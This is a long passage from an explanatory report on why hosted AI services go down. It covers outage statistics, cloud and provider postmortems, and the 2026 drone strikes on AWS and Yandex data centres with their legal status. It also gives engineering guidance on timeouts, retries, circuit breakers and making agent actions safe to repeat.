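Independent trackers that add up the hours with an open incident report far higher numbers. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) shows that OpenAI had at least one incident open during 433 of July's 744 hours. For February, IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) counted 282 hours of incidents at Anthropic, 80 at OpenAI and none at xAI, which makes Grok. These totals overstate downtime, because a billing fault counts as much as a complete outage. A 66-hour incident that Anthropic (2026) logged in November affected only people signing in to the iPhone app with an Apple account.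 Companies that post few incidents also look better in these totals.

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer run of the companies' incident reports. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. Failures at both companies followed weekly and monthly patterns, which fit causes such as busy hours and engineers' working days.

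### Why the chat website is less reliable than the model

As in the earlier example of seven systems, the availabilities of components in a chain multiply, so five components that are each available 99.9% of the time give about 99.5% availability, or 44 hours of downtime a year. A service can therefore be down this much even if no single part is especially unreliable. Anthropic reports roughly this level of availability for Claude's API.

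The same arithmetic helps explain why both companies' chat websites are down more of the time than their programming interfaces. If Claude's website needs everything the programming interface needs, plus a login system and a store of past conversations, then those extra parts worked 99.65% of the time (98.82 / 99.17) in the 90 days to 10 June. At that rate, they add about 31 hours of downtime a year. The same calculation for ChatGPT in the summer gives 99.70%. On 24 August, people twice had trouble logging in to Claude's website for a few minutes.

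Real components don't fail independently. In a chain, this slightly reduces total downtime, because two parts that are down in the same hour cause only one hour of outage. Common-cause failures, like the one at CME's data centre, do much more harm to backups, because they can disable a part and its backup together.

### Small changes that spread

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. In its postmortem, OpenAI traced the outage to a new monitoring program. The program's configuration made every server in a cluster send demanding queries to the control plane, and each query took more work in a larger cluster. Ten times as many servers therefore meant roughly a hundred times the load, which is why OpenAI's tests on a smaller cluster had shown no problem.

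The servers needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses, but could otherwise have kept running without it. They had stored recent addresses, which hid the fault while OpenAI continued to install the program elsewhere. When the stored addresses expired, the servers lost contact with one another. The engineers soon knew the cause, but they needed the control plane to remove the program, and it was too overloaded to respond. They had to shrink the clusters, block other requests and add capacity before they could access it.

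A failure at a cloud company can be just as hard to undo. On 20 October 2025, the DNS record for the DynamoDB database in AWS's Northern Virginia region became empty. According to AWS, two copies of an automatic program were updating the record at different speeds. The slower one replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, and the faster one then deleted the old list as out of date. Engineers had to restore the record by hand and finished almost three hours after the failure began.

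The outage continued after the database recovered, because the system that starts new virtual servers relied on the database to keep track of its physical machines. That system now faced such a large backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them. New servers didn't start normally again until about 14 hours after the database failed. The AI search service Perplexity was among the many services that went down.

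A model can also become unreachable while its own servers work normally. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic between many websites and their users, changed the permissions on a database. A query then returned duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network every few minutes, and the program that reads it crashed because the file exceeded a fixed limit.

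The change had reached only part of the database, so it sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones. Cloudflare's network repeatedly recovered and failed again, and its engineers at first suspected an attack. People couldn't reach services including ChatGPT and Claude. IsDown's *Access issues affecting OpenAI websites* (2025) shows that OpenAI blamed an unnamed third-party provider at 14:08 UTC, nearly three hours after Cloudflare's failure began.

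### What went wrong at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's postmortems from June and July 2026 describe similar failures. On 2 June, a new configuration made an internal service repeatedly open connections to a system that many others shared. OpenAI says this slowed API responses and kept some people from logging in to ChatGPT. It also disabled the system that enforces Codex's rate limits, so Codex customers received messages that they had sent too many requests. Customers who believed these messages would have looked for a fault in their own programs.

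On 14 July, a change to web routing sent too much of ChatGPT's traffic to a small part of the available capacity. ChatGPT's website was hard to reach for 40 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. Eleven days later, a new configuration was incompatible with a service already in use. Engineers removed it within an hour and tried to block it. According to OpenAI, a bug in the deployment system made the block ineffective, and the system automatically reinstalled the configuration about an hour and a half later.

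After incidents on 2 June, 14 July and 25 July, OpenAI promised each time to better control how it introduces changes. The usual control is to try a change on a few servers first and stop if errors rise. This works poorly for faults that appear only at full scale, as one did in December 2024, or that take effect everywhere at once.

The outage of 23 July, which an automatic traffic filter prolonged, began at a supplier that OpenAI doesn't name. The supplier was almost certainly Microsoft, since a failure in its West US region started at the same minute, 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, according to Petri's *Microsoft*. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) points out that a repair meant to make the network more reliable set off the failure. A bug in Microsoft's maintenance software added more devices to the repair and removed the routes that carried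 traffic into and out of the region.

*The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) reports that programs running entirely inside the region were unaffected. OpenAI's services depended on systems on both sides of the break, so requests between those systems failed. OpenAI's engineers took 65 minutes to start moving traffic elsewhere.

Hosting a model in several regions doesn't help if the fault is in software they all run. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a problem in March that caused errors in its hosted version of GPT-5.2 in seven regions for about 20 hours.

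Repairing the original fault doesn't always restore the service. OpenAI's *Increased errors for ChatGPT* describes an incident in which a database failed at 3:30 a.m. and the supplier repaired it within 55 minutes, but errors continued until 7:08. ChatGPT's web servers were failing their health checks, the automatic tests that take faulty servers out of service. Each server removed left fewer to handle the traffic. OpenAI believed at the time that users' repeated retries had triggered the failed checks. The service recovered after engineers changed the health check.

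### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of 3 September, US time. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) called it unusual for the three to go down at once. The times below come from Notebookcheck, Xinhua and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37 to 12:56 | One model, Claude Sonnet 5, returns errors |
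| 13:23 or 13:26 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and through its programming interface |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins to keep people out of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error, though it later records more errors |
| 16:16 | Claude recovers |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| About 17:00 | The last Grok services recover |

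ChatGPT's failure was the most visible, with more than 35,000 US reports on the complaint tracker Downdetector at the peak, compared with about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) nevertheless lists the incident as minor. Some reports said Google's Gemini also failed, but Google announced no outage and its cloud status history shows none.

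SpaceXAI said its computing centre in Memphis had suffered an outage and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Bell (2026) also reported this in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier, and OpenAI cited the routing error. None of these statements links one company's outage to another's.

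### Shared site, moving users or coincidence

A shared site best explains the Claude and Grok outages. Anthropic rents all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing Memphis would remove only part of its capacity. That fits with customers seeing a high rate of errors on many Claude models rather than a complete shutdown.

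The timing also supports this explanation. Anthropic logged errors affecting its models or main services on at least nine of the 15 days from 12 to 26 August, so a Claude incident on the same day as a Grok outage could easily be a coincidence. But if Claude has one incident a day, starting at a random time, the chance that it starts within seven minutes of a given Grok failure is only about 1% (14 of the day's 1,440 minutes). This estimate is rough because status pages give approximate starting times.

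Some doubt remains because Anthropic has not confirmed the link. It attributed a different problem on 28 August to "an upstream cloud provider", but did not do so this time. It is also unclear how one failure would have affected both services. If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, Grok must run mainly on other machines, so the fault would have to be in something the sites share, such as a network link or a control system. SpaceXAI's apology does show that the Memphis outage affected at least one outside customer.

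ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect with the other two. OpenAI blamed routing, not demand, and IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that users saw "404" errors, which mean a page doesn't exist. Misdirected requests would explain these errors better than overloaded servers would. Some users on X suggested that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ChatGPT's trouble began about 80 minutes after Claude's, which left time for a surge to build as Americans started work. But judging by the complaint figures, Claude and Grok probably had far fewer affected users than ChatGPT normally serves.

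A surge could still have contributed indirectly. Extra traffic might have led OpenAI's engineers or software to change the routing, or programs that automatically switch providers might have added load that complaints from individuals don't reflect. No published evidence supports either possibility.

ChatGPT's incident could quite plausibly have been a coincidence. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, or about one a day. At that rate, the chance that at least one would begin during Grok's three and a half hours of trouble is roughly one in seven. Few of those incidents were as disruptive as this one, so a coincidence is less likely than that, but the 14 July outage shows that OpenAI can have a serious routing failure without a competitor's outage to trigger it.

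Other reports blamed Microsoft's East US region, where all three companies supposedly rent capacity. Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's record for that day, and AWS and Cloudflare had reported no major failures either. A smaller supplier that all three use could have failed, but no published evidence suggests this.

### When AI companies rent from one another

Anthropic came to depend on SpaceXAI's data centre partly because SpaceXAI had trouble using it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceXAI had tried to connect the site to two others more than 10 miles away. The links were too slow, the network was ageing and the site contained several generations of Nvidia chips. Anthropic now pays $1.25 billion a month for the site.

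Such deals put idle chips to use when capacity is scarce, and without them Anthropic might have had to turn customers away. But two competing models can then fail together, even though different companies built them and run them with different software. A customer who pays for both as a precaution usually can't find out which data centres, networks or suppliers the two share.

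## What happens when a data centre is attacked or its cables are cut?

A data centre that many services share is an attractive target in a war. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked commercial data centres. Two of the owners, AWS and the Russian technology company Yandex, permanently lost some of their customers' data.

### The strikes on AWS in the Gulf

After US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, which host US military bases. AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck its infrastructure in the UAE and that two of the three availability zones in its UAE region were down. Nearly 36 hours after its first report, it confirmed that drones had hit two UAE sites directly and that another had struck close to a site in Bahrain.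 According to The Stack, a technology news site, this was apparently the first military attack on a data centre belonging to one of the largest cloud companies.

Drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings and cut the power, and at some sites the water used to fight fires did further harm. Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage. AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups elsewhere and send their traffic to other regions. Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026) lists three large banks, two payment platforms and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem among the businesses that had outages.

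The damage proved worse than it first appeared, as Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, describes.

| Date | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Drones hit two sites, and two of three zones fail | A near miss damages one site |
| April | – | A second zone fails, which takes the whole region offline |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in one zone and continues work on the other two | AWS gives up on all data held only in the region |

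In March, AWS described damage to a single site in Bahrain, but in September it said that the damage had spread over several zones and exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. The April failure explains at least part of the difference between the two accounts.

The word "only" in the table matters because customers with a usable copy in another region could restore it there. AWS said most customers in both countries had already moved. It promised news of the UAE's restoration "in the coming months" and another update on Bahrain in early 2027, so neither region had a date for returning to normal.

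### Why three zones were not enough

Customers often spread a service over three availability zones so that it can survive the loss of one. If each zone were down 0.1% of the time and the zones failed independently, any two would be down together for about a minute and a half a year. That calculation is reasonable for accidents such as burst pipes and blown transformers, but not for a military attack, because an enemy can choose to hit several zones on the same night.

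Losing a second zone does much more harm than losing the first, partly because many databases store a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only when at least two copies confirm it. These databases can keep accepting changes after one zone fails. If a second fails, they stop, even though the last copy may be undamaged, because there is no way to confirm that it is up to date.

The surviving zone also runs out of capacity. Suppose a service normally splits its work evenly across three zones and has enough machines for any two to handle all of it. Each zone can then carry half the total, so if two fail, the third can serve only half the customers, even if every other part of the service still works.

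In the UAE, the failures spread to AWS's basic computing, storage and database services. According to the September notice, AWS was also still repairing infrastructure that the region's zones share. An application can't recover in the surviving zone if it needs a shared system that has failed.

Some government agencies, banks and healthcare providers couldn't move their workloads abroad because, as Christian points out, the law requires them to keep their data inside the country. They could either wait for the damaged region to recover or break the law. Even if a provider has a working copy of its model in Europe, a hospital can't use it if it isn't allowed to send patients' records there.

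### The strikes on Yandex

Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centres for two weeks before Ukraine hit a Yandex data centre. From 23 September, Russian forces damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, some more than once. The Russian Defence Ministry claimed that these sites handled intelligence for the Ukrainian military, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that the ministry also called the campaign a "forced digital detox".

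Ukrainian drones then hit three of Yandex's six main data centres in four days. The first attack, on 8 October, started a fire at Sasovo and shut the site down. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that NetBlocks, which monitors internet connections, measured Yandex's connectivity at about 70% of normal that day. The second disabled several modules of the Kaluga site on 9 October, and the third shut down a site in Vladimir on 11 October.

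After drones hit Yandex's data centres, people across Russia couldn't order taxis, make payments or read their e-mail, and Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, stopped working. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that other companies' services also failed because they ran on Yandex's cloud, including continuous glucose monitoring for people with diabetes. Users in at least three Central Asian countries, far from the attack, lost taxi and food-delivery services.

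Yandex had prepared to lose one of its six sites, but it lost two and part of a third. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* cites a BBC report that the company regularly rehearsed shutting down one site and moving its work to the others. If the sites were equal in size and had just enough capacity to pass that test, losing two would leave capacity for 80% of the work, and losing three would leave 60%. Yandex switched its cloud to emergency mode after the third strike and advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors.

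By 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services but not every feature, according to Moskva News Agency's *Работа всех сервисов «Яндекса» для пользователей и бизнеса восстановлена* (2026). Experts quoted in the Russian press expected replacing the hardware to take about six months, while Antipov (2026), in *До года на восстановление. «Яндекс» рассказал о последствиях удара по ЦОДу*, says restoring the Sasovo data centre could take up to a year.

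Yandex admitted in November that it couldn't restore 2.84% of the customer data in its cloud. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates this at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Its cloud file store automatically keeps copies at several sites, but customers who rented virtual machines had to arrange their own backups or pay for the backup service.

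The damaged sites also held Yandex's three supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir, which it uses to train language models and run its services. All three use Nvidia's A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace because of export controls. On 26 October, Yandex said that none had been damaged and that it was already installing them elsewhere, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026). This is the company's own account, and Yandex has a reason to reassure investors, but it shows that a building can burn without the loss of every valuable machine inside.

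### Size, fixed location and integration

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, national security fellow Connor Martin argues from both cases that data centres are especially vulnerable because of their size, their fixed locations and the integration of their systems.

Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. An average data centre has covered about 100,000 square feet, somewhat more than a football pitch, and the largest AI sites are far bigger. Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI, was originally planned to cover ten square miles. Iran has explicitly threatened the campus, and the project is reportedly under review.

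But a large site is also harder to destroy completely. The Kaluga strike disabled several modules, not the whole data centre. Size is a greater weakness when all the buildings depend on one substation or cooling plant, because a drone that hits that equipment can stop the chips in every building.

The contents of a data centre can be moved even though the building cannot. Martin's contrast between data centres and the B-1 bombers that the US moved out of Britain in October is therefore too strong. Ten days after Martin's article appeared, Yandex announced that it had moved its supercomputers. A model's weights are even easier to move. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a link of 10 gigabits per second, provided the company has already set up a secure route that its defences against theft allow.

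A provider that loses a site can keep its model but lack the machines to run it. A replacement site needs chips, power and cooling, any of which can cause a delay. Even when chips are available, large power transformers commonly take two years or more to arrive. Chips rescued from the old site can be reused only if another building already has suitable power and cooling.

This also limits how much a war in one region can affect the leading AI services. Three US sites, Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene, hold about a fifth of the computing capacity at the 99 sites Epoch AI lists, and all three are far from the fighting in Ukraine and the Gulf. Losing any of them would seriously harm the company that uses it, but the strikes so far have hit ordinary cloud regions and Yandex, which is well behind the leading developers. Martin expects the Yandex attacks to have minimal effect on the global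 AI race.

### When the cables fail and the servers don't

A cut cable doesn't damage a data centre's chips or data, but it can slow some customers' access or cut it off. Submarine cables carry nearly all internet traffic between continents. Most breaks are accidents, usually caused by fishing gear or a ship's anchor. Networks routinely reroute traffic, so customers may notice nothing unless several cables fail close together.

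Undersea cables in the Red Sea have been cut twice in recent years. In February 2024, the cargo ship *Rubymar* drifted with its anchor down after Yemen's Houthi forces hit it with a missile, and it probably cut three cables. The Hong Kong telecommunications company HGC estimated that the cuts affected a quarter of the traffic passing through the Red Sea. Repairs took months, partly because the repair ships needed permission to work in Yemeni waters. In September 2025, cables were cut near Jeddah, probably by a ship again, but with no missile involved. The cuts slowed connections in South Asia and the Gulf, and Microsoft warned its cloud customers of longer delays on routes through the Middle East.

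For a chatbot, the delay from a detour is small. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so an extra 10,000 kilometres adds 50 milliseconds in each direction. The first word of an answer arrives at least a tenth of a second later, or somewhat later still if the application has to open a new connection. After that, the text appears at the usual speed. An agent that makes 12 calls to a model one after another, about the average in Hausfather's logs, would take a little over a second longer.

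Lost capacity can matter more than distance, even though text uses very little of it. The rack in Epoch AI's example writes 400,000 tokens per second. With the mix of long prompts and short answers that Nixon and colleagues recorded, and at four bytes per token, its prompts and answers would total about 200 megabits per second. A thousand such racks would need 200 gigabits per second, or 1% of a cable that carries 20 terabits per second. The danger is that video, file transfers and other traffic crowd onto the remaining cables at the same time, so packets arrive late or get lost and requests to a model fail.

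A deliberate attack could cut more cables than an accident does and make repairs dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in October 2026 Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. That threat weakens the case for moving applications to Europe, the most obvious response to the March strikes. A Gulf company that moves them avoids the risk of a drone hitting its local data centre, but its users then depend on the cables for every request. If all usable routes failed, they could reach only a local copy of the model.

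### When a data centre is a lawful target

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The US and Iran are not, but states widely accept its basic definition of a military target as binding on everyone. An object must pass two tests:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

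A data centre that processes drone footage for an army, or runs a language model for its intelligence staff, could pass both tests, whether or not the army owns it or is its only customer. A data centre that serves only shops and taxi services fails the first test, even if its loss would hurt the enemy's economy. The US takes a broader view than most states and also counts some objects that sustain a country's ability to fight, such as oil exports that fund a war, so more data centres could qualify under its view.

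Even when these tests are met, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. This is especially hard to judge for a shared cloud, because the attacker may know that one tenant is military but not that another monitors the blood sugar of people with diabetes. An injury caused by a failed medical service clearly counts as harm under this rule, but frozen payments fit it less easily, and lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object" that an attacker can damage.

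If the Ukrainian sites handled military intelligence, as Russia claims, that would support treating them as targets. But the claim would have to be true of each site, and "digital detox" sounds more like a description of pressure on civilians. Kyiv called its strikes a response to the Russian ones, but the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine would also need to show what military use its targets had. The data centre at Sasovo shares a site with a machine-tool plant that serves defence companies, and Meduza found it unclear which was the target. But two more strikes on Yandex in the next three days make it hard to believe that the drones hit its data centres by chance.

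Defenders must also, as far as feasible, keep military targets away from civilians and protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once fighting starts. A government that runs military work on machines used by hospitals and banks gives an enemy a reason to attack those machines. Separate buildings would reduce that risk, but the army would lose the cheap spare capacity that makes a shared cloud attractive.

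### What protection costs

Data centres have long had defences against power cuts, broken network links and small fires, but few have any against drones. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings themselves. Russia's defence and digital ministries discussed such measures after the Yandex strikes.

Air defence protects the service as well as the data, because it can stop a drone before it hits the data centre, but it is expensive to sustain. A long-range attack drone can cost tens of thousands of dollars, while an interceptor for a system such as Patriot costs several million. Guns and jammers are cheaper but have a shorter range, so a campus of several square miles needs many of them. Most governments won't let a cloud company operate missiles, and an army short of interceptors may prefer to defend power stations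 and cities.

The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Meduza describes data centres as defenceless against drones, except for those in Cold War shelters, which several European companies already run. Thick rock would protect disks and chips well, but it would do less to keep the service running, because a 1,000-megawatt underground site would still need cooling equipment, power lines and usually a substation on the surface. An attacker could stop the service by hitting those, though the owner would have a good chance of saving the data and restarting after repairs.

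Spreading servers over more sites limits what an attacker gains from each strike. After Ukrainian drones hit its large warehouses, the Russian online retailer Wildberries decided to spread its stock over smaller ones, and Meduza suggests that Yandex may do the same. *Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026) calls for "digital strategic depth", by analogy with the distance an army can retreat before an enemy reaches anything vital. Inference suits dispersal because each copy of a model can run independently. Training is harder to split, as SpaceXAI found in Memphis.

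A company with more sites also needs less spare capacity. To keep full service after losing *k* of *n* equal sites, it must buy extra capacity equal to *k* / (*n* − *k*) of what it normally needs.

| Number of sites | Extra capacity to survive one loss | To survive two | To survive three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 200% | Impossible |
| 6 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 12 | 9% | 20% | 33% |

With six sites, Yandex would have needed two and a half times as much spare capacity to keep everything running after losing two sites as after losing one. With twelve smaller sites, it could have survived losing two with the same spare capacity that six sites need to survive losing one. But each site needs its own power connection, network links and staff, and an enemy with enough drones can attack more of them. Companies would also lose some of the savings that led them to build large sites.

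A company can instead build in a safer country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm their rivals, which is a strong argument against concentrating expensive AI chips within range of a hostile state. Building elsewhere is less useful to the people who live within that range. The Middle East had one cloud data centre in 2018, and providers have opened 18 new cloud regions there since, partly because local customers want fast connections and their governments want data kept at home. Christian thinks governments may eventually have to allow backups abroad. Ukraine changed its law to let government data move to the cloud in February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion. A country that waits until the first strike to allow this may no longer be able to reach its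 data.

Insurance spreads the financial loss but doesn't restore the service or the data. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners need separate cover, and the cost of insuring assets in the Gulf has risen. The owner's policy may not help customers. Three days after the first strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to classify attacks with drones, missiles and other weapons as events beyond its control, and disclaimed liability for their consequences.

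## What should an application do when it cannot reach its model?

A company that builds an application on a hosted model can't prevent its provider's outages, but it can decide beforehand what the application will do during one. At the 99.5% availability that Anthropic reported for Claude's API last summer, the application would be without its model for about 44 hours a year.

### Sorting functions by harm

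Developers can list every function that uses the model and ask what harm would follow if the model were unavailable for a minute, an hour or a week. A minute covers brief faults and restarts, and an hour is closer to the length of the outages that providers have publicly explained. A week accounts for longer disruptions, such as the three weeks Yandex needed to restore the key functions of all its services after the drone strikes.

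| Function | After a minute | After an hour | After a week | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting wording for e-mails | None | Annoyance | Slower work | Stop |
| Summarising recorded phone calls | None | None | Missing records | Wait |
| Answering customers' questions | Some people give up | Phone lines fill | Lost customers | Run in a simpler form |
| Braking a vehicle | Possible deaths | – | – | Must never depend on a remote model |

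A function's place in the table can change as an outage goes on. Call summaries can wait for an afternoon, but if staff need them to answer complaints by a legal deadline, someone has to start writing them by hand after a few days. Developers should also check which other programs use each function's output. A summary that nobody reads may still be essential if another program uses it to pick out calls from customers in distress.

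### Timeouts for streamed answers

An overloaded server may leave a request waiting without ever returning an error, so a program needs a timeout, a limit on how long it waits. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends basing the timeout on measured response times. A developer who can accept losing 0.1% of healthy requests would make it just long enough for 99.9% of them to finish. A longer timeout ties up memory and connections, but a shorter one is riskier because a slight slowdown then makes every request time out, and the retries can turn the slowdown into a complete outage.

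A single time limit for the whole request doesn't suit streamed answers. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 400 tokens takes 8 seconds and one of 10,000 takes more than three minutes. A 60-second timeout would cut off the long answer while it was running normally, and if the model didn't respond, a user with a short question would see an empty screen for a minute. The application can instead set separate limits for connecting, for the first token, for the pause between tokens and for the whole answer.

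The wait for the first token is the best sign of overload, because Nixon and colleagues found that overload delays the start of an answer far more than the rest. The limit on this wait has to be longer for long prompts because prefill takes longer. It is harder to set for reasoning models, which may write hidden text for minutes before the first visible word. If the provider sends progress signals during that time, the application can measure the time since the last signal.

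If the model's response is cut off partway, a chatbot can show the partial answer and mark it as incomplete. A program that extracts a patient's allergies from a record should discard the partial answer, because a doctor could mistake an incomplete list for the full one.

### Retries that multiply

Many failures are brief or affect only some servers, so a second attempt often works. It also adds to the load on a service that may already have too much. AWS therefore advises programs to wait longer after each failure and to add a random element, called jitter, so that programs that failed together don't all return together. One common rule is:

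wait = a random time between 0 and the smaller of (first limit × 2ⁿ⁻¹) and the maximum

An application that cannot reach its model should wait a random time before each retry, and double the limit on that wait after each failure until it reaches a maximum. With a first limit of 1 second and a maximum of 30, it waits up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds after successive failures, and then up to 30. If 1,000 applications fail at the same moment and all retry exactly 8 seconds later, the recovering service receives 1,000 requests at once. If they spread their retries randomly over those 8 seconds, it receives about 125 a second. Applications should also give up after a few attempts.

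Retries do the most damage when several layers of software make them independently. For example, a phone app might call a company's server, which calls a gateway, which calls the provider, with up to three attempts at each layer. When a customer taps a button during an outage, the gateway calls the provider three times before it reports a failure. The server then tries the gateway twice more, bringing the total to nine calls, and the app tries the server twice more, bringing it to 27. If the model reads an average prompt of 5,800 tokens before each call fails, a single tap makes it read about 157,000 tokens. AWS gives the same calculation for five layers, where one action becomes 243 calls.

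AWS's Java library makes three attempts by default, according to *Configure retry behavior in the Amazon SDK for Java 2.x*, so a developer who adds a retry loop around it has two layers of retries. Badly matched timeouts make this worse. If the app times out and retries while the gateway is still on its second attempt, it starts a new chain of calls alongside the old one.

AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises retrying at only one layer. For a hosted model, the best choice is usually the layer next to the provider, because it receives the original error and can retry without repeating the work of the layers above. Those layers should wait long enough for it to finish all its attempts.

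The application also has to decide which failed requests to retry. By convention, error codes from 400 to 499 mean that something is wrong with the request, so sending it again is usually pointless. Codes from 500 upwards mean that the server has failed. This convention is unreliable. In OpenAI's outages of 2 June and 3 September, faults at OpenAI produced errors that indicated a problem with customers' requests. If many requests that worked a minute ago now get such errors, the application should treat this as an outage.

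### Circuit breakers and simpler modes

A circuit breaker temporarily stops an application from calling a failing service. For example, if half of the last 20 calls failed, the application might make no calls for 30 seconds and then send one test request. If that request succeeds, the application gradually resumes normal traffic.

AWS is wary of circuit breakers because they switch the application into a different mode, which is hard to test and can delay recovery. It prefers to give each program a quota of retries and to limit them to a fixed rate once the quota runs out. AWS's *Retry behavior* lists such a quota among its libraries' default settings. The quota protects the provider's servers, but each new user still has to wait for a timeout. If an application has a useful simpler mode, a circuit breaker is worthwhile because users get that mode immediately. Each model needs its own breaker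 because one provider's models can recover hours apart, as Claude's did on 5 June.

Work that can wait should go into a queue on the company's own storage. The queue can take much longer to clear than the outage lasted. If a company summarises 600 calls an hour and its rate limit allows 800, a two-hour outage leaves 1,200 calls waiting. The backlog then shrinks by only 200 calls an hour, so catching up takes six hours. Each job should have an expiry time, so that the company doesn't use this limited capacity on summaries for meetings that have already taken place.

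Stored answers can replace the model for common questions whose answers rarely change, such as a shop's opening hours. The application should show the date of each answer and must never reuse one that contains another customer's details. To find the right stored answer, many applications search by meaning, using a hosted model that turns the question into numbers. That model may be down too, so the application should use keyword search during an outage.

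Fixed rules can handle simple decisions. A form with five choices can send a complaint to the right department, though it will annoy people whose problem fits none of the choices.

As a last resort, the application can hand the work to people, but there are rarely enough of them. If a chatbot normally handles 900 of 1,000 enquiries an hour and staff handle the other 100, an outage gives the staff ten times their usual work. The application therefore has to put a customer with a stolen bank card ahead of one with a question about delivery times, and tell the second customer how long the wait will be.

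### Agents cut off halfway

An agent makes many calls to a model and acts on the results, so an outage can leave a task half done. If one call in 200 failed at random, about 6% of 12-call tasks and 63% of 200-call tasks would have at least one failed call. Real failures cluster, so they interrupt fewer tasks than that, but an interrupted task may have to wait hours.

Suppose an agent's task is to check a customer's order, refund £40 and write to the customer. The model becomes unreachable just after the application has sent the refund. If the application later restarts the task from the beginning, it may refund the £40 twice.

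To avoid making the same payment twice after an outage, the application saves the state of the task after every step. Before each action, it records what it is about to do under a unique number, and afterwards it records the result. When the model returns, the application skips any action that has a recorded result. If an action has no recorded result, the application sends the same instruction again with the same number, and the payment system recognises the duplicate. An action is called idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. AWS notes that a timeout doesn't prove that an action failed, and its service for renting virtual machines accepts such numbers for this reason.

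The application must supply the number, not the model. If the model processes the same task twice, it may word the instruction differently or choose another step, and the payment system would treat the result as a new request. For the same reason, the application should resend the saved instruction instead of running the model again.

Some actions have no such protection. An e-mail system, for example, will usually send the same message twice if the request is repeated. Before retrying, the application has to look for the message among those already sent or ask a person to check. It also has to confirm that the facts still hold, since a customer may have obtained the refund by telephone during the outage. Where possible, the agent can use the model to plan the whole task first and leave the irreversible steps to an ordinary program, which can finish them without the model.

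### When the failed model is a safety filter

Some applications use a model as a filter, to check another model's inputs or outputs or to screen e-mails, payments or posts. If the filter doesn't respond, the application can let everything through (failing open) or block everything (failing closed).

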